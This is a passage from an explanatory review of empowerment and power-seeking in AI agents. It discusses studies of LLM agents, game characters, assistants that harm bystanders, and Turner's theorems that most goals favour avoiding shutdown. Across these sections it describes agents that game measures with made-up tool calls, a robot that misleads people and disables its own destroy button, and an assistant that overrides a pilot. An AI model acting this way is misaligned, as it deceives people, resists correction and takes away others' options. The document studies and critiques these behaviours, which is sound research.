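True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative scores are estimation errors. Song and colleagues explain that the networks learn from a limited sample and only approximate the two probabilities. Each score also contains an unknown leftover term, and these terms may not cancel in the subtraction. If they average to zero over all actions, the overall estimate is sound, but they could still be negative for wrong passwords and positive for right ones. Scores for one kind of action are therefore less reliable than an agent's average, and part of the gap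 between right and wrong passwords could be bias.

Even with exact probabilities, an action's score would measure how far its consequences differ from what usually follows in that situation, not how many pages it opens. Suppose half of all passwords are correct and always work, and a wrong one always ends the attempt. A correct password and a wrong one then score 1 bit each, because each determines what happens next. If the agent instead gets in on a later try after half of its wrong entries, a correct password scores 0.42 bits and a wrong one 0.21. Measuring how much control a login adds would require comparing the empowerment of the agent's situation before and after it.

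The experiment shows that the score can reflect a gain in access even when the estimator has no built-in definition of a login. It doesn't show that GPT-4o sought access for its own sake, because the agent's instructions included the address of the page with the credentials, and it needed the main panel for its assigned task. An agent that did seek access for its own sake would have typed the same password and received the same score. Song and colleagues also say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent seeks power. A test of motive would need tasks that the agent can finish without logging in, with the credentials still easy to find.

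Training EELMA's estimator for WebArena added about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs, and the estimates stabilized with about half of the data. Each score requires a later observation, so a monitor using EELMA can flag a login only after it happens.

### Training language models to seek novelty

Song and colleagues leave training on EELMA for future work, and warn that optimising for empowerment could lead to gaming of the measure or unsafe exploration. Their own failures suggest how. The small Qwen models raised their retail scores by accident when they made up tool calls, and a training reward would encourage them to do it more. (One existing method, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), trains coding assistants to increase the user's empowerment instead of their own.)

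Curiosity and novelty rewards, by contrast, have become common in language-model training, though many apply only to the text the model writes. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers to which it assigned low probability, and caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward so that the model isn't encouraged to give strange but wrong answers. *ExTra* (2026) rewards an unusual answer only if it is correct. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that a model can raise some of these scores by writing incoherently, and that no one has compared the methods on a shared benchmark. An unusual line of reasoning doesn't give a model access to more websites or tools, so the relevant experiments are those in which the model acts on an environment.

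Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, trained a small Qwen model on simulated household tasks and online shopping. They added a penalty to the task reward, equal to a fortieth of the reward for success, each time an observation repeated an earlier one from the same episode. An episode with L observations, n of them distinct, therefore has a total penalty of (L − n)/40 of the success reward. With 50 observations, 30 of them distinct, the penalty is half that reward. Among episodes of equal length, this rewards the agent for reaching more distinct observations, but the agent can also limit the penalty by finishing sooner.

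The penalty works well in the household tasks because invalid actions there tend to return the same message, so the agent is penalized for every failure after the first. It would work less well for the retail tasks in τ-bench, where a new invalid call can produce a new message, which would count as a new observation.

In *ScreenExplorer* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a model with three billion parameters used a real Linux desktop without an assigned task. Its reward combined changes on the screen, differences between earlier and later screens, the error of a separate network that predicted the next screen, and bonuses for correctly formatted actions and relevant descriptions. Without the prediction-error reward, the model struggled to learn to use the desktop at all. With it, the model reached deeper pages but also got stuck clicking the first news item or opening video sites, which resembles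 the noisy-television problem.

In *What You Think is What You See*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents predict in words what they would see next, and rewarded them when the image didn't match the prediction. The reward tended to vanish early because the small network that linked words to images quickly learned superficial matches. Resetting that network from time to time restored the agents' incentive to explore.

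*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (Tian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rewarding reach. It counts a step in a web application as new if the step runs code that no earlier step has run. This measure is harder to inflate than a count of new screens, though triggering an unfamiliar error message may also run new code. Tian and colleagues let a general-purpose model explore 86 applications, kept each episode up to its last new step, and trained their own model to imitate what remained. They tested their model on ten other applications, where it sometimes got stuck clicking on items behind a pop-up window.

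| Study | What the researchers measured | Comparison | With novelty training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupty and colleagues | Distinct locations visited in unfamiliar homes | 4.87 without the penalty | 6.88 |
| Dupty and colleagues | Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% without the penalty | 85.9% |
| Niu and colleagues | Average diversity of screens | 0.17 to 0.21 before training | 0.51 to 0.52 |
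| Li and colleagues | Overall task score, with sparse task rewards | 0.76 without curiosity | 0.80 |
| Tian and colleagues | Steps out of 50 that ran new code | 5.9 and 8.4 for two other open models | 20.7 |

The household experiment is the cleanest comparison, because its two agents differed only in the penalty. Tian and colleagues compared different models with different kinds of memory, so their lead can't be attributed to novelty alone. A novelty bonus also doesn't always help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model that searched for documents gained more new abilities from a plain task reward than from a task reward with an added bonus for retrieving an unusual set of documents, although the two training runs used different amounts of computation.

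None of these studies reports that an agent gained new permissions, accumulated money or computing power, or acted to keep itself running. Visiting more locations and running more code for the first time extended an agent's reach, but only within environments it was already free to use. Agents also had little chance to do more, because the desktop tests lasted 10 steps, the household tasks lasted at most 50, and there was little to own or protect. The lack of such reports is therefore not evidence that novelty rewards are harmless. The modified shop would allow a better test. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a novelty bonus and one without, and count how often each uses a password that its task doesn't require.

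## When one agent's options come at another's expense

When two agents share a world, each can increase or reduce the other's options. A designer can build this into an agent's reward by adding or subtracting the other agent's empowerment.

### Companions and opponents in a dungeon game

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a computer-controlled companion that supports a player without knowing the player's goal. At each turn it chooses the action with the highest expected score:

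score = a × own empowerment + b × player's empowerment + c × transfer empowerment

*Transfer empowerment* is how much one agent's actions can change what another agent perceives. It keeps the companion close enough to help. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, turned the same formula into an opponent by making b negative:

| Character | Own empowerment (a) | Player's empowerment (b) | Transfer empowerment (c) |
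|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Opponent | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

In the companion's dungeon, characters take turns to move one step, shoot or wait. The companion predicted how the player and the enemies would reply to its next action, then measured empowerment over two further turns. It shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, even when that enemy was no threat to the companion. It followed the player through a narrow corridor that an agent seeking only its own empowerment would have avoided, and it stayed diagonal to the player to avoid blocking the way. When enemies threatened both of them, the companion dodged first and then rescued the player if the player could survive a hit, but sacrificed itself if the next hit would have killed the player.

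This behaviour needed two corrections. In most games an injured character can do everything a healthy one can, so the companion ignored attacks on the player until the player could die within its two-step horizon. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made actions fail more often as health fell. A character with five reliable actions in open space has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment, but only 1 bit if every move fails half the time. The change turns a distant danger into an immediate loss of control, which replaces lookahead with little computation, but the designers had to know in advance that health mattered. The companion also assumed that the player was equally likely to take any action, including shooting it, so it sometimes kept out of the player's line of fire. To correct this, the researchers excluded any player action that would probably kill the companion from its predictions.

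The opponent measured empowerment over three steps. On a platform surrounded by lava, it stood in the player's way. When Guckelsberger and colleagues let it push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back. They then let it heal the player, an ability no ordinary enemy would use. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed the player whenever death was close, which kept the player alive but too weak to reach the platform. In another level, the opponent stepped on triggers that fired distant turrets at the player.

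The designers made the opponent hostile by giving the player's options a negative weight, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent that seeks only its own options will attack others. The healing is more informative. The opponent kept the player alive and helpless because it could still affect a living player, which raised its own empowerment. When the researchers lowered the weight on this empowerment, the opponent let the player die.

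The Game AI Research Group (2020) describes the evidence for both characters as qualitative and observational. The researchers chose the levels, abilities and weights and reported what they saw, so it is unclear how reliably the formula would produce such behaviour elsewhere. The computation needed for the opponent also grew exponentially, as it did in the early maze experiments.

### Helping someone without knowing their goal

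In *assistance by empowerment*, an assistant's reward is the person's effective empowerment rather than its own. Song and colleagues applied the same measure to language-model agents. Suppose a person can reach four rooms, and an assistant can unlock a door to four more. If the person uses all the rooms equally, unlocking the door raises their empowerment from 2 bits to 3. The assistant can do this without working out which room the person wants, which is hard to infer and may change. But it would also unlock the door for someone who wanted to stay where they were and have lunch brought to them.

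Such a helper can also get in the way if its horizon is short. In one maze, an assistant that counted another agent's reachable positions blocked the entrance to a narrow tunnel, where the other agent would have had little room to move. With a longer horizon, the assistant stepped aside and let the other agent reach the reward at the far end.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to programming assistants, which often suggest a long block of code that goes wrong halfway through. Its method, Empower, trains a language model to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. It takes an existing program, cuts it off at a random point, and finds the longest continuation that satisfies

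−log₂ p(continuation | program so far) < η

Here p is the probability that a language model gives to the continuation, and η is a threshold. Language models generate text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the joint probability is 0.84 for the first three and 0.34 for all four. With η = 0.32, the joint probability must stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

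An inequality links Empower to empowerment. The programmer's next token can't carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about the token itself, so writing predictable code gives a programmer little influence. But a token can be hard to predict and still change almost nothing, as with an unusual variable name. Empower never measures whether the programmer can do more after accepting a suggestion, so it is better described as a rule for stopping when the model is uncertain, with empowerment as the motivation.

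The researchers trained the assistants on 4,138 programming problems with solutions written by another language model. They then tested them on 554 new problems with a language model in the programmer's role. This simulated programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The alternatives were untrained assistants and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length:

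| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Solved with Empower | Solved with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Gemma 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every pairing, although the lead of two percentage points is within the margin of error. The abstract gives an average gain of 192% over ordinary training. Compared with training on the next 20 tokens, only one pairing has a gain close to that figure (from 9.7% to 28.2%), and the smallest gain is about 30%. The tables don't include a simulated programmer working alone, so we can't tell from them whether Empower was better than no assistant.

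In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order: Empower and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen said they would rather use Empower. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they accepted from Empower. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and they were about half as long.

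People therefore seem to like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. The study didn't measure whether they gained control over their programs. It also used a much looser threshold than the simulation. With η = 4, which people in a pilot study had tended to prefer, the assistant learned continuations with a joint probability as low as 6%, so it wasn't limited to obvious ones.

### What happens to bystanders

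The paper on Empower warns that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would become a general power-seeker, and argues that training it to empower people instead avoids this risk. But an assistant that serves one person can still take options away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving none for the rest of the team.

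They measured this effect in grids of five by five cells with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked toward a goal, and a new goal appeared when they reached it. The assistant learned either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach the current goal, and the bystander never counted in its reward. The measure of harm was

loss = bystander's total empowerment with a random assistant − total with the trained assistant

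The totals add up three-step empowerment over an episode of 50 steps, with slightly less weight on later steps. If the bystander has 2 bits per step with the random assistant and 1.5 with the trained one, the loss is 25 bits before this weighting. Yang and colleagues report how often the loss was positive in 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant:

| What the assistant could do | Trained for the user's empowerment | Trained for the user's goal |
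|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any positive loss, however small, so comparing two equally harmless assistants could give a rate near 50% through estimation error alone. The 96% is therefore much stronger evidence than the 43% or the 56%. The layouts also made losses more likely, because the program that generated them boxed the user in and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's path. This meant that the assistant always had a user to free and the bystander usually had options to lose.

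The difference between the two objectives is more convincing, because the assistants being compared had the same layouts and abilities. This difference was small for assistants that had to stand next to a box to move it and large for those that could move any box. Assistants with more ability harmed the bystander less often under one objective and almost always under the other, so ability alone doesn't determine the harm.

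In the layouts with the greatest losses, Yang and colleagues found a different cause for each kind of assistant. The assistant that could only push boxes moved them toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The one that could also pull made a narrow gap between boxes and stood in it. The one that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander as interference. The assistant trained for empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone, because its estimate of the user's options assumed that the bystander would move at random.

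In the remaining case, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant that could move any box left this one in place because the user's goals never appeared there. This counts as a loss for the bystander compared with a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident, but not compared with an assistant that does nothing.

The estimate also leaves out the assistant's later behavior, which the definition includes. To calculate empowerment, the program fixes one agent's first action, then has every agent, including the assistant, move at random for the rest of the three steps. The estimate therefore captures the positions that a trained assistant brings about, such as boxes in the way, but it treats an assistant that would keep blocking the bystander at every step as if it would move at random.

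Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander must lose overall if the assistant chooses harmful trade-offs often enough. For example, if the assistant makes ten extra choices that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, and the bystander gains at most 3 bits elsewhere, the net loss is at least 2 bits. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict which assistants will make such choices.

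One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 110 other layouts, where an agent had to pick up a key before its goal would count. The ordinary empowerment assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In those 106, the joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. With the joint reward, the bystander reached more goals but the user reached fewer.

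### Protecting a person's last choice

An assistant that maximises a plain sum of empowerment can also leave one person with no choice. Suppose the user can reliably reach 8 goals and the bystander 2, which is 3 bits plus 1 bit. If an action leaves the user with 32 goals and the bystander with only one, the total rises from 4 bits to 5, so the assistant will take it.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that rules this out. They measure one person's power by the goals the person could reach:

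W = log₂ X, with X = Σ V(g)²

V(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they wanted to, given their mistakes, what they know, and what the AI system will do. Squaring favours reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while one who has a 50% chance of reaching any of four goals has none. The AI system then tries to keep this penalty low, now and in the future:

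penalty = (Σ 1/X)^1.1

The sum covers everyone affected. In the example, Σ 1/X rises from 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.63 to 1/32 + 1 = 1.03, so the system rejects the trade. No gain for a person who already has at least two options can offset reducing someone else from two options to one. The system also chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best one, to limit the damage if the measure is wrong.

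Using this objective in place of lookahead still takes a lot of computation, because the system has to estimate how likely each person is to reach every possible goal and how its own later actions would change that. The method also gives a lot of weight to the distant future. In the single experiment, a robot shared a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way in all five training runs. The experiment had no second person, so it didn't test the part of the formula that protects people from each other.

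Most of the other results are calculations for small invented situations. In some, the robot's behavior is attractive. If the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, the robot asks for confirmation twice before carrying out an order. It also limits how many options it offers, because too many would lead to more mistakes. Heitzig and Potham also list less attractive effects, which are more useful for judging the proposal.

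The robot may end up with more power than the person, even though its objective gives no value to its own power. In one example, the robot opens boxes of switches that control parts of the world, and fewer than half the switches in each box have readable labels. It gives the person the readable ones and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box. It would also use the switches it kept if that were necessary to open the next box.

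The robot may also mislead people. Suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. If each knows what the other will do, only one cooperates, and that person has a one-in-three chance while the other is certain to succeed. Each would cooperate if they expected the other not to, so the robot gets a better score by making both believe the other won't cooperate.

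Finally, the robot restricts some choices for the sake of later ones. It withholds a pill that would put the person into a permanent coma unless the person is extremely unlikely to take it. It usually leaves its own pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. In one calculation, the robot's help gives the person the equivalent of 100 goals, and the person presses each working button 1% of the time. The robot then disables the destroy button even if the person would have almost as many goals without that help, but it disables the pause button only if the person would have about one goal without it.

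Heitzig and Potham point out that these effects occur only when they increase total human power, so they may not be undesirable. This defence holds only if their measure of that power is right, which is the point in dispute. They also suggest a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

### Whether human empowerment is a safe goal for an AI

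Some supporters go further and argue that a very capable AI could safely aim at human empowerment without learning much about what people value. Knowledge, health, wealth and influence help with almost any long-term goal, and several theorems describe this convergence under certain conditions. They conclude that an AI that increased people's long-term options would do roughly what they wanted, whatever their goals were and even if those goals changed. Such an AI would need a good estimate of human empowerment. Supporters reply that a selfish AI would need much the same estimate for itself and would have to understand other minds anyway, so the main difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one is whose options it tries to increase.

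The game characters illustrate this last step on a small scale, since the companion and the opponent use the same formula with different weights. If changing the weights is enough to turn a companion into an opponent, a mistake about whose options count, or about which future being is still the same person, could do great harm.

Critics object that people value some things for their own sake. Evolution may have made play enjoyable because playing made animals more capable, but people usually play cards for fun. An AI that maximized only their options would favor more useful activities. It would also favor earning money and never spending it, because every purchase reduces their options. A similar problem appeared in AvE, an early method of assistance by empowerment that helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When its developers gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the program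 overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

Supporters answer that the lander's horizon was too short. Given limited fuel and a life after the mission, landing would keep more options open than hovering until the crash. This is right about the lander, but only because landing leads to further options. The argument doesn't cover irreversible choices that people make for their own sake. Supporters also accept that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, and suggest that an AI could learn their short-term wishes separately. Someone then has to decide where the short term ends, and raising a child or keeping a promise can take decades. The AI would have to learn about these values too, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

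The formula also doesn't distinguish between giving people resources and changing the people. An AI could raise someone's empowerment by making them more ambitious and less interested in their friends. Supporters think a highly capable AI would find it easier to produce wealth for people than to change them. That may often be true, but it offers no protection when changing the person is easier.

The premise that goals converge is plausible for means but fails for ends. Two people who want opposite things may both be glad of more money today, but they will disagree about how to spend it. The premise therefore supports building an AI that gathers resources for people and lets them use those resources up, even on things that leave them with fewer options, but not one that treats their options as the goal and resists when they want to give some up. The argument also treats human empowerment as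 a single quantity, although the user and the bystander in Yang and colleagues' grids often needed the same space. An AI that served both would need a way to weigh one person's options against the other's, and knowing that both want more options doesn't provide one.

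## When more options mean more power: the theorems and their limits

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises the idea that some means are useful for almost any goal. It proves that in certain environments, a perfect planner would keep its options open under most goals. An empowerment agent also keeps its options open, but it does so because it is rewarded for having them. Comparing the two agents shows when a reward for options can replace planning and when it leads to behaviour a planner would not choose.

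### How POWER differs from empowerment

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, POWER, averages over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

For each reward function R, V*(s) is the value of state s under the best possible policy. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the discounted total into a reward per step.

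Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent can move to only one end state and must then stay there, its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. With two end states to choose from it is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4, because the highest of k draws averages k/(k + 1). Empowerment in these three cases is 0, 1 and 1.58 bits. Both measures rise with the number of options, but POWER cannot exceed 1, while empowerment has no upper limit.

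POWER also depends on the states an agent passes through, which empowerment ignores. Suppose an agent passes through one of several intermediate states on its way to one of several final states. In one world the intermediate state determines the final state, and in another the agent can choose the two independently. Turner and colleagues point out that empowerment over any fixed number of steps is the same in both worlds, because it depends only on where the agent can be at the end. POWER is higher in the second world, where the agent can collect the best reward at each stage. If empowerment measured control over the whole path instead of its end, it would also be higher in the second world.

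POWER takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a separate planning problem for every goal in the average. It is useful for judging whether a substitute for planning picks out good states, but it isn't a substitute itself.

POWER also assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. In that sense anybody can win the lottery, because some ticket would win. Turner and colleagues give an example with two rooms, each offering an astronomical number of actions. In the left room, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the right room, two of the actions each lead to their own end state, and all the rest lead to a third. With the uniform rewards above, the right room has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so for that agent the right room is worth only 1/2. The researchers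 therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the policies an agent would really follow. The difference between the two versions is roughly the difference between potential and effective empowerment.

### Why most goals favour the larger branch

The main theorem is proved by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent at a fork can turn left, toward one end state, or right, toward three. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the left end state's reward with that of one on the right makes right the better choice. Each reward function that favours left can therefore be paired with one that favours right, and some that favour right remain unpaired.

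Turner and colleagues prove that this works whenever two conditions hold:

- The larger region contains a copy of the smaller one. That is, some exchange of states, in pairs, turns every course the agent could follow in the smaller region into one it could follow in the larger.
- The agent can enter either region only by making this choice.

At least as many shufflings of a given reward function over the states then favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. If the agent also can't return to the fork after choosing the smaller region, the larger region has at least as much POWER under most shufflings. Neither result depends on the discount factor.

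Few worlds are so symmetrical. A looser condition is enough for an agent that maximises only its long-run average reward, because the only states that matter are those where it could stay permanently. Being switched off is one such state, and the agent can't leave it. If several others are available, most ways of shuffling the rewards among these states make one of the others the best, so most goals give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, most reward functions therefore favour escaping the ghost, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's own score.

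The route with more POWER isn't always the best one. In a counterexample from the same paper, one road leads to three possible end states and another leads to only two of the three, but more directly. The first road has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, yet it is the best choice for only a third of goals, those for which the extra end state is the best of the three. For other goals it is a detour. An agent that always headed for the state with the most POWER would take the first road whatever its goal.

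### A fork where planning and empowerment disagree

The fork with one end state on the left and three on the right also shows how a planner differs from an empowerment maximiser. Suppose the four end states have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. A planner that knows all four values goes to the best end state, which is equally likely to be any of them, so it turns right in 3/4 of cases. An empowerment maximiser always turns right, because the right branch offers 1.58 bits of empowerment and the left branch offers none.

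Now suppose the left end state is known to be worth 0.9. The planner turns left whenever all three values on the right are lower, which happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The empowerment maximiser still turns right because its calculation doesn't include the values of outcomes.

| What the planner knows at the fork | How often it turns right | Empowerment maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| No values until after it has turned | Always | Always |
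| All four values | 75% | Always |
| All four values, and the left one is 0.9 | 27.1% | Always |
| Only that the left one is 0.9 | Never | Always |

In the first row, the planner will learn the values only after turning. It expects 0.75 from the right and 0.5 from the left, so it agrees completely with the empowerment agent. In the last row, it can get 0.9 for certain from the left or expect 0.75 from the right, so the two agents disagree completely. Knowing even one value can be enough to reverse the planner's choice, so empowerment replaces planning best when the agent must act before it knows what it wants.

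Turning right also helps only if the agent then uses its options to get a better outcome. An agent that turns right and later picks the best of the three outcomes gets 0.75 on average, not far below the fully informed planner's 0.80. But all three end states leave an agent with zero empowerment, so a pure empowerment maximiser has no reason to prefer the best one. If it picks at random, it gets 0.50 on average, the same as if it had turned left.

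The disagreement shrinks as independent options multiply. If the left outcome is worth 0.9 and there are thirty end states on the right, a planner that knows all the values would turn left only 4% of the time. The disagreement doesn't shrink if the extra options are nearly the same in value. If the three outcomes on the right always share one value, a planner turns right only half the time, while empowerment remains at 1.58 bits as long as the agent can tell the outcomes apart.

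### Agents that don't plan perfectly

No trained agent follows a perfect policy in a complicated world, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of perfect planning with a weaker one. A decision-maker is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever its settings lead it to favour A, rearranging those settings makes it favour B. If n different rearrangements do this, and they never produce the same settings twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

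In the Pac-Man example, the player can die immediately, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of these and a fruit in four, so an agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility survives in twice as many cases as it dies. An agent that picks outcomes at random also passes the test, as does an agent that has a setting from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the setting is 1, but an agent that always chooses death fails.

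It matters a great deal whether the settings rearrange rewards over actions or over outcomes. In Montezuma's Revenge the player has five possible first actions. If the settings only assign rewards to actions, four times as many settings favour one of the other four actions as favour climbing down, and this would be true even if climbing down were the only way to survive. Retargeting over actions favours the larger set of actions, as the mobility count in chess did. Only retargeting over outcomes gives an agent a reason to stay alive.

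Retargeting an agent also requires a training method that can reach the alternative outcomes. The learning method DQN never gets out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change to its reward can send it elsewhere. A method that can explore three more rooms may find a sword there, in addition to the key in the first room. It can stay in the first room if the key is worth more, but will leave for the sword if a designer swaps the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable. They speculate that such methods will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world under most reward settings. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it doesn't determine which settings developers will choose or what goals an agent will learn from them.

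The theorem holds trivially for an empowerment maximiser, which never chooses the smaller branch at the fork, whatever values somebody assigns to the outcomes. Changing those values therefore cannot retarget it. A designer can instead change which variables count as an outcome, which is how the simulated ant came to walk to the middle of its arena in one experiment and to a ball in another.

### A lower bound on average reward

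These theorems show which choices most goals favour, but not how much reward an agent gets from having options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) contains a bound of that kind for an assistant that tries to increase a person's effective empowerment:

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how consistently the person chooses actions that serve their goal. If β also equals e, an effective empowerment of 0.04 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) guarantees an average reward of at least 0.2, and 0.16 nats guarantees at least 0.4. Doubling the guaranteed reward takes four times as much empowerment. The guarantee is only a minimum, so a person with little empowerment may still earn a high reward.

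The bound depends on four assumptions:

- Every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely to be the person's goal.
- With suitable behaviour by the person and the assistant, every state is reachable from the start.
- The person is more likely to choose actions of higher value, to a degree set by β.
- The horizon is long enough, though the theorem gives no number.

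The first assumption has much the same effect as assuming independent uniform values at the fork. The result is an average over all goals, so it need not hold for people with one particular goal, such as the paper's couple who want a child even though they will have fewer choices of holiday.

One assumption in the proof also weakens the link between empowerment and control. The proof treats the very distant future as independent of the present state and action, which is true only in worlds without irreversible choices, so it is false for the fork. In the proof, an action still carries information about the distant future because it reveals the person's goal. Someone who walks to the kitchen probably likes being there, and will probably be there often in later years. At that horizon, this information measures how well actions reveal goals, not how much they change the world. The same ambiguity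 affected the scores of language-model agents that typed words into a search box.

The experiments give the method some separate support. In the cooking game Overcooked, an assistant trained to empower a simulated cook scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the cook's reward. The empowering assistant also did best in the two other kitchens. In a grid world with obstacles, an assistant that took the most empowering action at each step did far worse than one that also valued empowerment at later steps. So even with a reward for options, the assistant benefited from taking the future into account.

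### Whether an ideal agent would seek options for their own sake

Turner and colleagues describe agents that seek power as a means to other goals. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can also come directly from an empowerment term in what the agent maximises. Their argument concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, which considers every computable world and plans over all possible action sequences. A related design, Self-AIXI, avoids the exhaustive search by predicting its own future actions and learning from experience.

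Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI that is meant to pull its current policy ζ toward the optimal policy π*. They then write

variational empowerment = empowerment − total difference between π* and ζ

The difference is zero only when the two policies give every action the same probability. As the agent learns, they argue, the difference vanishes and variational empowerment reaches its maximum, so an ideal agent maximises empowerment. The steps have very different standing:

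| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| A learned estimate of empowerment equals the true information minus the error of the decoder | Standard identity |
| The policies π* and ζ can take the place of the perfect and the learned decoder | Interpretation |
| Self-AIXI eventually earns as much reward as AIXI | Proved in earlier work, if the true world is among those the agent considers |
| The difference between π* and ζ therefore falls to zero | Asserted, but two policies can earn the same reward with different actions |
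| An ideal agent therefore maximises empowerment and seeks power | Does not follow |

The second step is doubtful because a decoder infers actions from their outcome, while a policy chooses them before the outcome exists. The paper's notation also defines the outcome as a history that includes the actions. Taken literally, this would make every action sequence a distinct outcome, so even buttons that do nothing would add to empowerment.

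The last step doesn't follow, because a learned estimate of empowerment can rise while the agent's options stay the same, as with the robot's decoder. Even an agent in a dead end would reach its maximum variational empowerment, which is zero. The planner at the fork is a direct counterexample, since it follows the optimal policy and still chooses the branch with no empowerment whenever the best outcome is there.

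A narrower claim still holds. Hayashi and Takahashi imagine two regions with equal short-term reward, one of which gives the agent more control. An agent that maximises only that reward has no reason to prefer either region, while an agent with an empowerment bonus prefers the one with more control. This is nearly true by definition and doesn't depend on AIXI. The paper contains no experiments. Resource gathering in Crafter is an example of this behaviour, but there the designers had chosen the inventory as the outcome to control.

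### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics of Turner and colleagues but doubts that it supports fears of an AI system taking power from humanity. He first distinguishes finding something useful from pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The fear of a takeover depends on the further claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower everyone permanently.

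This gap is narrower for agents rewarded for options directly. Such an agent has no separate goal that options serve, and its reward doesn't account for other people unless a designer includes them. It is still unclear how much power such an agent would seek. The block-world agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, and a short horizon or a narrow choice of outcome variables can limit how much an agent seeks.

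A second objection is that an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering people. Thorstad notes that POWER is an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and an agent could want it to save whales. He also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that removing humans from control might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Both points also apply to empowerment. An agent can gain options without taking anyone else's, and whether it harms bystanders depends on whether they need the same space or resources.

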